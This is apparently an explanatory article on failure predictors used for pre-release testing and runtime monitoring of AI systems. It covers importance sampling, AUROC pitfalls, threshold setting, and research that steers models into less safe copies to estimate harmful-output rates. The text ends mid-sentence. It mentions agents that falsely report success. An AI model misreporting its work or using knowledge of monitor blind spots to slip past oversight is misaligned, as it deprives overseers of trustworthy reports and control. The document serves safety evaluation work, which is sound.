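# Using the same learned failure predictors for offline evaluation and for runtime monitoring

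## What a failure predictor is and the two jobs it can do

A failure predictor is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely another system is to fail on a particular case. Engineers build failure predictors for driving software, robots and language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Before release, testers can use the scores to focus on the cases most likely to go wrong, as DeepMind researchers did in 2018 when they searched for rare failures of simulated agents. After release, developers can use the scores to decide when to raise an alarm, block an answer or hand control to a person. Both uses need an estimate of the same quantity, so a developer might reasonably train one predictor for both. But testing and monitoring are supposed to give two separate chances to catch a failure, and sharing a predictor may make them less separate.

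The basic method predates today's chatbots. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes it for robots. Engineers collect cases where a robot's vision network succeeded and cases where it failed, train a second network to tell them apart, and run the two networks side by side. When the second network predicts a failure, the robot can hand control to a human operator or switch to a less capable but safer mode.

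### Systems, failures and scores

The system under test is the model, agent, robot or vehicle whose failures someone wants to predict. A failure is an outcome that its developers have decided to count as unacceptable, such as a collision or a wrong answer. The failure predictor is a function f that takes a case x and returns an estimate of a probability:

f(x) ≈ P(the system fails, given x)

Here x can be an input, the state a robot finds itself in, or a whole exchange between a user and a chatbot.

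A failure predictor outputs a probability partly because the same input can lead to different outcomes. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky et al., 2026) put three questions about antibiotic doses for patients with kidney failure to six free chatbots. When one investigator repeated a question to the same chatbot, the recommended daily dose varied by 0 to 1,000%. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) therefore treats success as a rate, measured as the fraction of sampled answers to each question that are correct. It used 50 samples per question for small models and only 5 for a larger one, because sampling from the larger model takes more compute.

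The running example is an assistant that answers questions about medicines and gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 queries. That rate is illustrative, and measured rates on difficult material are much higher. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of medical consultation cases, depending on the model. Most of those errors were omissions, though, and everyday traffic would presumably contain many easier questions.

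### What the predictor reads

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) sorts external monitors by whether they analyse a model's input, internal representation or output. Much the same division works for language models.

An assessor reads only the input. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes it as estimating the distribution p(v | s, i), where v is the result that system s will get on case i. Each row of training data contains descriptions of a case and a system, and the system's score on that case. Ordinary test results can therefore serve as training data, and one assessor can cover many systems. Given a question about a toddler on dialysis, an assessor could return a high score before the medicine assistant answered, but it could not tell whether the particular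 answer was wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), with activation vector x_j at token j, the score is

σ( (1/n) Σ w·x_j + b )

The weights w and the offset b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Some probes run before the model starts its answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes use the activations at the end of the question, and *No Answer Needed* (2025) also predicts correctness from the question alone. Other probes run while the model is generating its answer.

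A predictor that uses a model's internals is not necessarily more accurate than one that uses only the visible answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and format. When two language-model judges supplied the labels, the simple features predicted correctness better than the probes, because the models tended to fail by writing obviously incomplete fragments. The difference did not show up under cruder, keyword-based labels. A fluent answer that gives a dangerous dose would be harder to catch from surface features, but the comparison is easy to run and worth making for any probe.

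A classifier safeguard is a separate model that reads the text going into or out of a language model and can stop the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) distinguishes input classifiers, which read the prompt, from output classifiers, which read only the response. The paper's exchange classifier reads the prompt together with the response as the model produces it. The medicine assistant would need an exchange classifier because "give 400 mg" may be right for an adult and dangerous for an infant, and the response alone doesn't show who the patient is.

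### The two jobs

A search guide is a failure predictor that testers use before release to choose which cases to test. A runtime monitor is a failure predictor used after release, and its score can trigger an alarm, a block, a human review or a fallback. The working conditions for these two uses differ in almost every respect.

| | Search guide | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | Testers, who can select, alter or generate cases | Users and the outside world |
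| Does anyone learn the true outcome? | Yes: testers run the case and check the result | Seldom, and often late; a blocked action may leave no outcome to check |
| Time allowed | Hours or days | Usually milliseconds to seconds |
| Cost of a false alarm | One wasted test | A refused user, a needless stop or a reviewer's time |
| Is a good ranking enough? | Usually: testers work down the list until the budget runs out | No: the monitor needs a threshold, the score above which it acts |

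Testers who want to know the true failure rate, as well as find examples of failures, must reweight their results, because they have tested risky cases more often than those cases occur. Testing risky cases more often and then reweighting the results is called importance sampling.

### Measuring a predictor

Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is the share of real failures that the monitor misses, or one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. If a monitor scores an exchange repeatedly, this rate depends on whether you count by step or by sequence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a safe sequence triggers the monitor at any step, so a long conversation has many chances to produce one.

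Both rates change with the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On maths problems, the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.78 for one model on its low reasoning setting and 0.64 on its high setting, where the model solved more problems.

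*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two programming tasks to show that a high AUROC can mislead. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and 1 wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Yet within either task it does no better than chance, since all ten attempts have the same score.

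*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports the same pattern in real coding agents. A score based only on how many other models failed an issue reached 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's steps reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once difficulty and the model's general ability were known. A run can fail because the issue is hard, because the model is weak, or because this attempt went badly, and retrying with the same model helps much only in the last case.

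A predictor is calibrated if its scores match the actual failure rates, so that about 20% of the queries it scores at 0.2 end in failure. Calibration is separate from ranking. Dividing all of a calibrated predictor's scores by ten ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. If 0.1% of medicine queries end in failure, a predictor that gives every one of them a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated on average but can't pick out the dangerous ones.

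### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

The base rate is how often failures occur among all cases. For the medicine assistant it is 0.001. Suppose a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 100,000 queries arrive. About 100 will produce a dangerous dose, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags 1% of those, or 999. Of 1,089 alarms, 90 are real:

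90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

This share of real failures among the alarms is the monitor's precision. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though both of the monitor's error rates are low. The undetected failure rate is how often the released system fails without the monitor flagging it. With 10 missed doses, that rate is 1 query in 10,000.

The same effect shows up in practice. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were fabricated, roughly 24 of every 25 flags from one leading model would be false. The base rate doesn't change how the tools rank, but it does affect whether people would tolerate using them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can foresee unethical actions. At an assumed base rate of 8%, no model met its lenient bar of 70% precision with at most 25% of cases missed.

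When failures are rare, the priority is to lower the false positive rate. If the medicine monitor kept its recall and cut its false positive rate from 1% to 0.05%, precision would rise from 8% to about 64%. Fewer false positives also help users. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguard refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its usefulness, and that the newer version flags 0.05%.

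When the same predictor is used to guide a search, by contrast, 8% is very good. Testers who drew only from flagged queries would find a dangerous dose in about one of every 12 tests, compared with one in 1,000 if they drew queries at random.

### Predicting failure and detecting harmful requests

Many safeguards on language models instead predict whether a user's request is harmful, regardless of how the model responds. The probes of Kramár and colleagues, for instance, detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A nurse who asks the medicine assistant for a dose is making a harmless request, so even a perfect detector of harmful requests would miss every dangerous answer to such a question.

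Even for harmful requests, predicting whether a prompt is malicious differs from predicting whether a model will respond harmfully. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels the responses of seven openly available models to 6,000 prompts. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% led any model to respond harmfully, and of those 509 prompts only 18 did so for all seven. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since two of the four prompt collections used "malicious" to mean an attempt to inject instructions. The models were also fairly small. Still, when guards trained on the outcomes were given only the prompt, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe.

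The mismatch also runs the other way. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may refuse an openly harmful prompt yet give an unsafe response to a subtly reworded one. Its predictor reads the activations just after the first token of the response and is trained on labels based on the finished response, so it is a failure predictor in the full sense.

A detector of harmful requests can stand in for a failure predictor under two conditions. First, the failure must consist of complying with a harmful request. Otherwise the detector misses failures that follow harmless requests, which lowers recall. Second, the model must usually comply with harmful requests, or the operator must be willing to block exchanges that would have ended in a refusal. If the model often refuses, the detector flags many exchanges that would not have failed, which lowers precision. Help with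 biological weapons plausibly meets both conditions, because an operator loses little by turning such requests away. Dosing errors don't meet the first condition, because a model can give a wrong dose in response to a harmless question.

### Why share one predictor, and why sharing may fail

The strongest reason to use the same predictor for both jobs is that failure labels are scarce. To collect 1,000 dangerous doses by random testing, the assistant's developers would need about a million queries and someone qualified to check each answer. Mishra and colleagues found only 1,535 harmful responses among 41,944, even though half the prompts in the pool were supposedly malicious. A predictor that guides the search finds failures faster, and each failure it finds is a training example for the monitor.

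Scoring is also fast and inexpensive, so a predictor that can run live can also score a test set at almost no cost. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that wrongly report success. It takes 1.19 milliseconds per run, while a call to a language-model judge takes about 4,000. When the detector flags 10% of runs, half of its flags are false, so the paper recommends using it to sort cases for human review and advises against letting it act alone.

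However, if the same predictor does both jobs and gives a dangerous query a low score, testers are unlikely to try that query and the monitor will not stop it. The predictor may also become less accurate when developers repair the failures it found, and users may learn which queries it lets through.

The two jobs may also need different information. Knowing which tasks are hard is what a search guide needs, and it is enough for a monitor that sends every hard question to a pharmacist, but it does not help a monitor decide whether a particular run is going wrong. *EarlyEval* (2026) presents a predictor designed to make testing agents cheaper by forecasting outcomes early. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked it on repeated attempts at the same coding tasks, its AUROC across all tasks was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but within a task it stayed between 0.45 and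 0.52 through the first five steps. They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget. In one setting, using knowledge of task difficulty to choose what to attempt raised the number of solved tasks from 53 to 162. In another, stopping bad runs early began to help only once the monitor's AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors they measured scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

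## Guiding offline tests with a learned predictor

A search guide is most useful when failures are too rare for random testing to find. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n random runs all pass is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

To bring that chance down to 5%, testers need np to be about 3, or about 3/p runs. The medicine assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 queries, so testers would have to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. If they found no failures in 3,000 answers, they could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that a failure rate is below ε takes on the order of 1/ε runs. Measuring the rate takes more runs, because the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np). To get that error down to 10%, testers would need about 100 failures, and so about 100,000 checked answers.

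In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that releasing the car would do more good than harm. Random testing can take more runs than training. One simulated agent in the paper typically failed once in 110,000 runs, and its training took just under 300,000. A random test of 300,000 runs would still have about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures.

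These DeepMind researchers proposed training a failure predictor and using the limited number of tests on the cases it scored as likely to fail. Later methods for language models take much the same approach.

### Training the predictor on weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agents that had learned by trial and error in simulators. One drives a car around a track and fails if it hits a wall. The other controls a humanoid body that has to stay standing, and it fails if it falls. Every run begins from a starting condition x, which is the shape of the track or the initial pose of the body. Testers can choose x, but they can't control the other sources of chance in the agent and its surroundings, written Z. The true failure probability is

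f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1)

where c equals 1 if the run ends in a failure. The predictor f is a neural network that approximates f*. Because it needs only the starting condition, it is an assessor, and it can score thousands of cases in the time a single run takes.

The researchers trained f on runs recorded during the agent's training, because earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the final one. Using only runs of the finished agent would have the same problem as random testing, since 300,000 runs of the humanoid agent would yield only about three failures. The data came from the last 150,000 training runs in driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. The predictor also received two other inputs, how far training had progressed at the time of each run and how much random noise the agent's actions contained, which help to separate weak versions of the agent from strong ones.

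A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the fallibility of version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its runs contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. Nobody can learn h accurately for the final version, because it fails too seldom, but testers don't need h. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change which starting condition scores highest. It doesn't change the relative frequencies with which importance sampling picks each condition, either. What matters is the shape of f, meaning how the scores compare with each other, and not their overall magnitude. A runtime monitor, with its fixed threshold, is less forgiving.

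### Searching for a failure

If f were exact, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent over and over from the single worst starting condition. But a learned f may be wrong at exactly that point, and the worst condition may be hard to find anyway. The search therefore adds some variety:

1. Draw n starting conditions at random from their natural distribution.
2. Score all of them with f and pick the one with the highest score.
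3. Run the agent from that condition.
4. If the agent doesn't fail, draw n new conditions and try again.

Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 candidates for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid. Across five driving agents, the guided search needed a median of 5 runs to find a failure, against 1,000 for random testing. Across five humanoid agents, it needed a median of 33 runs, against 110,000 for random testing. In the median humanoid case, random testing would take about three days, and the guided search was 61 times faster even counting the time to train the predictor. With a tenth as many candidates, the guided search's medians rose to 23 runs for driving and 173 for the humanoid, still far below those for random testing.

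A simpler approach is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, and for one agent it found none. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on in training and still fail on others, so a predictor that generalises from those cases is more useful than a list of them.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the predictor may have given the failing cases low scores. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) points out that adversarial testing often overestimates how well a model meets its specification, because it looks for counterexamples.

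The researchers also never ran f as a runtime monitor alongside a released agent or measured its recall. Even among the top-scoring humanoid poses, each chosen from 10,000 candidates, only about 1 in 33 led to a fall, so alarms on those poses would have had a precision of about 3%.

### Estimating the failure rate

To estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, let π(x) be the natural density of cases, meaning how often each one occurs in use, and let q(x) be the density from which testers draw. After n tests, the estimate is

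p̂ = (1/n) Σ C_t · π(x_t) / q(x_t)

where C_t is 1 if test t ended in a failure and 0 otherwise. If testers run a case ten times as often as it occurs, each failure on it counts for a tenth. The expected value of each term is

∫ q(x) · (π(x)/q(x)) · f*(x) dx = ∫ π(x) f*(x) dx = p

The test density q cancels out, so the estimate is right on average for any q that is above zero wherever a failure can occur. Errors in f therefore make the tests less efficient but don't bias the estimate, as long as f is above zero for every case that might fail.

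The best q is the one that makes the estimate vary least. The variance depends on q only through ∫ π² f*/q dx, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is smallest when

q(x) ∝ √f*(x) · π(x)

If every outcome were certain, f* would be 0 or 1, the square root would change nothing, and testers would ideally run only the cases that fail. When risky cases usually pass, the square root keeps testers from concentrating too heavily on them. In practice, testers use f in place of f*. They draw a case from the natural distribution, run it with probability √f(x) and otherwise discard it. They divide each failure by √f(x) and multiply the final average by the mean of √f over many cases, which takes little compute because those cases don't have to be run.

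Suppose 1% of the medicine assistant's queries concern infants, and it gives a dangerous dose in 9% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.0009 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 1,000. The square roots of the two failure rates are 0.3 and 0.01. Multiplying them by the natural shares of queries gives 0.003 and 0.0099, so about 23% of tests should be infant queries, up from 1%. Each failure on an infant query then counts as 0.043 of a failure, and each failure elsewhere counts as 1.29. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about six times as many random queries.

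A single estimate can still be unreliable even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives half the infant queries the same low score as ordinary queries. Only about four of 1,000 tests would then be these misscored infant queries. In roughly 62% of evaluations, no query with a low score would fail, and the estimate would be near 0.00045, less than half the true rate. In the remaining evaluations, one or more such failures would each add about 0.0011 and push the estimate too high. If the predictor had scored those infant queries at zero, no number of tests would correct the error.

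Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor that underestimates the chance of failure in some cases will often make the risk estimate too low, but they give some reasons to worry less. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to score too high rather than too low, and their humanoid predictor gives higher scores to poses unlike any in its training data. Testers can also test at random in parallel and use that estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

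To check the method, they measured the true failure rates with 5 million random runs in driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then counted how many runs each method needed to estimate the rate within a factor of three 95% of the time. Guided sampling needed 750 runs in driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for random sampling. These gains, 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the gains in finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to draw on every common kind of failure, while a search needs to find only one. The same formula works if C counts only the failures that get past a runtime monitor.

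The researchers take the accurate estimates as evidence that the predictor covered all the important failures, since a group of failures scored far too low would have made the estimates erratic. That is reasonable for these experiments, but it relies on knowing the true failure rate from millions of random runs, and developers who could do that many runs wouldn't need the predictor.

Comparing agents may be the more practical use. Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so they couldn't be ranked. The guided estimates quickly identified the weak agents and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. Taking the last agent would have been a poor strategy because reliability didn't improve steadily over training.

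### Do weaker systems fail in related ways?

The approach depends on weaker agents' failures being related to the final agent's. Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Their weak and strong agents were snapshots from the same training process, which is a favourable case. Language-model developers would often like to learn from the failures of other models, including smaller ones and those built by other companies.

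The evidence is mixed on whether a predictor trained on weaker models' failures can find a stronger model's. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions about meeting transcripts that three OpenAI models answered badly. The search found failures on 5.2% of its questions for the strongest model, 10.1% for the next and 15.3% for the weakest. Every model tested, including models from other companies, failed on some of the same questions, and a predictor trained on weaker models could plausibly learn to find those. But failures carried over between models much more often in one direction than in the other, and the three models differed in the mix of errors they made. It is therefore unwise to assume that a weak model's failures cover a strong model's.

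*FailureScope* (2026) reports better results for prediction across models. It used the results of models with similar records to predict which tasks a held-out model would fail, and its average AUROC over 17 models was 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. One method's accuracy was 0.95 to 1.00 for six commercial models with dense test results, but fell as low as 0.51, about chance, for an older open model with sparse results. The improvement over the majority vote is probably more informative than the AUROC itself, because a predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks.

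*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of transfer to guide its search for failures. It calculates from other models' benchmark scores which questions models tend to pass or fail together. These correlations define a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every question and updates both as results arrive. The search favours questions where the predicted failure is severe or the uncertainty is large, so it doesn't keep returning to the same weakness. It can also use a language model to write new questions based on the hard ones. The method found failures at about two to five times the rate of other generation methods.

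Learning from the wrong source models can make the predictions worse, so Huang and colleagues group models by how they perform on other benchmarks and learn only from those in the new model's group. If the group contains fewer than three models, the system gives no estimate. This rule is sensible for a search guide, but it implies that the method helps least with a model that behaves unlike any earlier one.

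A predictor may also find more failures of a familiar kind without finding new kinds. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment on a Qwen model, using a score built from the model's internal activations and from rewordings already known to cause errors. The researchers fixed the score in advance and used it to search new rewordings of 241 questions that the model had answered correctly. The score helped identify individual rewordings that caused errors, but the search found no new type of rewording that reliably caused them.

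### Finding prompts that fail occasionally

A prompt can pass a test on a language model and still be dangerous. A prompt that produces a bad answer 2% of the time will produce none in five tries about 90% of the time, but at least one in 150 tries about 95% of the time. Sampling every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know which of the apparently safe prompts to sample more.

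Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested a predictor for this purpose in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark organised around risks named in regulations and company policies, and collected five responses to each from two small open models. A response counted as a failure if it was harmful or didn't properly refuse a harmful request. They then collected another 150 responses to every prompt, which they used only to check the predictions.

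For Qwen 2.5 7B, the overall failure rate hardly changed between the two batches, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the first five responses, 790 produced at least one failure in the larger batch. An evaluation can estimate the average failure rate accurately and still miss half the prompts that can produce a failure.

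The predictor was a set of decision trees trained on the five-response results. Its inputs were an embedding of the prompt (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and simple text features such as length and readability. To keep the test fair, the predictor never trained on prompts from the same intent group as those it scored. Among the 4,923 apparently safe prompts, 40.8% of the top-scoring tenth had hidden failures, compared with 16.0% overall, a 2.54-fold lift. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, hidden failures were rarer and the lift was 1.87-fold.

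Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed gave a 2.40-fold lift for Qwen and 1.68-fold for Gemma. Developers who don't want to train a predictor could get most of the benefit by testing more heavily around known failures.

The labels are a weakness of the study. A language model judged the responses, and it agreed with one author on only 80% of a sample of 200. A prompt that never really fails has 150 chances to be misjudged, so some of the 790 hidden failures may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge tends to err on certain topics, the predictor could partly be learning to predict those errors.

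The predictor also missed about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures, which fell outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score does not establish safety. They suggest that such scores might eventually guide controls on a released system, but they have not tested this on real traffic or on a system that has changed since the evaluation.

### Choosing which answers to label

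Testers may have thousands of questions but only enough money for experts to check the answers to a few hundred. Active testing uses a predictor to choose which answers to check, then reweights the results to estimate the model's average error over all the questions.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a second language model as the predictor, which they call a surrogate. They show it a few labelled examples and ask it for the probabilities of the possible answers to every question. Where the surrogate and the model under test disagree, the expected error is high, so testers pick those questions more often. Suppose there are N questions in the pool and a budget of M labels, and testers pick question number m with probability q_m from those that remain. The weight on its error is

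v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1)

If testers pick uniformly at random, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Questions that testers were unlikely to pick get larger weights, as in ordinary importance sampling. The extra terms correct for testers never labeling the same question twice.

The surrogate can be much weaker than the model under test. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well for evaluating the 70-billion-parameter version, and the method typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. On one dataset, however, the larger surrogate did badly. Berrada and colleagues examined the 45 questions with the largest errors and found that 75% were mislabeled. Because a method that selects for large errors will also select mislabeled questions, developers who use a search guide should recheck the labels on the failures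 it finds.

If testers use the predictor only to choose questions, a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, but if they also use it to fill in results for untested questions, its errors become part of the estimate. Berrada and colleagues compared the two approaches using a fixed predictor that takes little compute, and filling in results did significantly worse in most cases. Huang and colleagues do fill in results, but they keep updating their predictor as new results arrive. They report needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within one percentage point of the true score. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the new model's scores follow the same statistical pattern as the earlier models', an assumption that importance sampling doesn't need.

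### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Testers can also estimate rare failures without a failure predictor. They keep the prompt fixed and make the model itself more likely to fail, instead of choosing risky prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much ordinary tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to trick the models into answering. For each request, they took the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers.

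| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues make a less safe copy of the model. They average the model's internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe ones, and add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the copy's activations as it generates text. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy counts for a thousandth. To keep the weights stable, they can blend the two models' probabilities or switch to the original after the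 first few tokens.

This method matched the results of random sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Testers need access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside evaluation of closed models. Taking hundreds of samples per query would also be far too slow for runtime monitoring, so the method doesn't produce a predictor that could do both jobs.

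Testers still have to decide which prompts to examine, and their wording matters. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the safety training, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Testers therefore can't infer much about one wording from a precise estimate for another, and a search guide might help them find the dangerous wordings.

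In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the less safe copy by adjusting the model's weights. They tested this method on events as rare as one in a billion, in models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters. For certain events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling, even when training the copy is counted. Most of these events were easy to verify, such as the appearance of a particular token, so the method's accuracy on harmful behaviour by large agents is still unknown.

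Their analysis explains why low recall does more damage than false positives when a score guides sampling. High scores on harmless cases waste some samples, but if the score is low on real failures, testers rarely draw those failures, and each one carries a huge weight when they do. The same reasoning applies when the score guides a search, as with the infant queries above. Yang and colleagues add that testers can't use the weights observed so far to certify that they have covered failures they haven't yet seen. A run of tests that misses those failures will look stable and give a low estimate.

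*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative that leaves the model unchanged and requires no training. The method samples from the original model and shifts the budget towards informative partial answers as they develop.

Estimates of very rare events can also wrongly come out as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on small models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts often found no triggering prompts for the rarest events, so it returned an estimate of zero. An activation-based method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The paper's own method had less bias overall and did better when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the activation-based method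 did better when the scoring penalised underestimates more heavily. The latter scoring is probably more relevant to dangerous doses, where an underestimate could lead developers to release an unsafe assistant.

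## Turning a score into a runtime alarm

A search guide only needs to rank cases well, but the developers of a runtime monitor must also choose when to read the score, how to combine scores over a long answer or task, where to set the threshold and what an alarm should do. A poor choice on any of these can make a monitor ineffective even if its scores rank cases well.

### When to read the score

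In the simple design that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* examines, a predictor rescores the output after every token, reasoning step or turn of a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. If s_t is the failure score at step t, T is the number of steps and λ is the threshold, the monitor flags a run when

max(s_1, …, s_T) > λ

Developers can also average the scores. This reduces the effect of a single odd value, but a short dangerous passage can barely raise the average when it appears in a long stretch of harmless text.

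Scores taken later in a run draw on more evidence but leave less time to act. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained monitors to predict from an AI agent's steps so far whether its run would fail. They measured the lead, the fraction of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, and counted missed failures as zero. On web-browsing tasks, a monitor trained to predict failure within three steps caught 51% of failed runs with an average lead of 3.5%, while one trained to predict failure at any later point caught 66% with an average lead of 40%. On another benchmark, τ²-Bench, the second kind of monitor again had a longer lead (55% against 17%) but caught fewer failed runs (88% against nearly all).

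Recall alone can therefore overstate how useful a monitor is. On three of the four benchmarks, a basic anomaly detector caught every failed run, but its average lead was only 4% to 8%, which leaves an operator little to do except discard the result.

### How false alarms compound

Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of p each time it reads the score, and a safe task gives it n independent chances to raise an alarm. The chance that it stays silent every time is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

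1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate at each step and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of safe ten-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.95^10), and about 64% of safe twenty-step tasks. To flag only 5% of safe ten-step tasks, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per step.

Scores from the same task are seldom independent, so developers can't work out the false alarm rate per task from the rate per step. If a monitor falsely flags 5% of safe tasks at each of ten steps, the rate per task is 5% when it flags the same tasks every time and 50% when it never flags the same task twice. Developers therefore need to measure the rate on whole tasks, which they can do by recording the highest score in each safe run and setting the threshold on those maxima, as Huang, Hu and colleagues did.

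*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared alarm thresholds set independently at each point in a robot's run with thresholds that took the whole run into account. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm. For one robot-control model, whole-run thresholds scored 0.74 and the separate ones 0.62. The separate thresholds raised alarms much earlier, but too many of those alarms were false.

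### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, developers need a calibration set of cases with known outcomes that they didn't use to train the predictor. Only the safe cases matter for limiting false alarms. The strictest usable rule sets the threshold at the highest score among n safe cases and raises an alarm only above it. A new safe case from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that it sets off a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1), and 19 safe cases are enough for a 5% target.

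That guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn, and a particular set can be unlucky. The true false positive rate exceeds α only if all n calibration scores happened to miss the top fraction α of safe scores, which has probability (1 − α)^n. With 19 cases and α = 5%, this is 38%. To keep the risk of a bad threshold below δ, developers need

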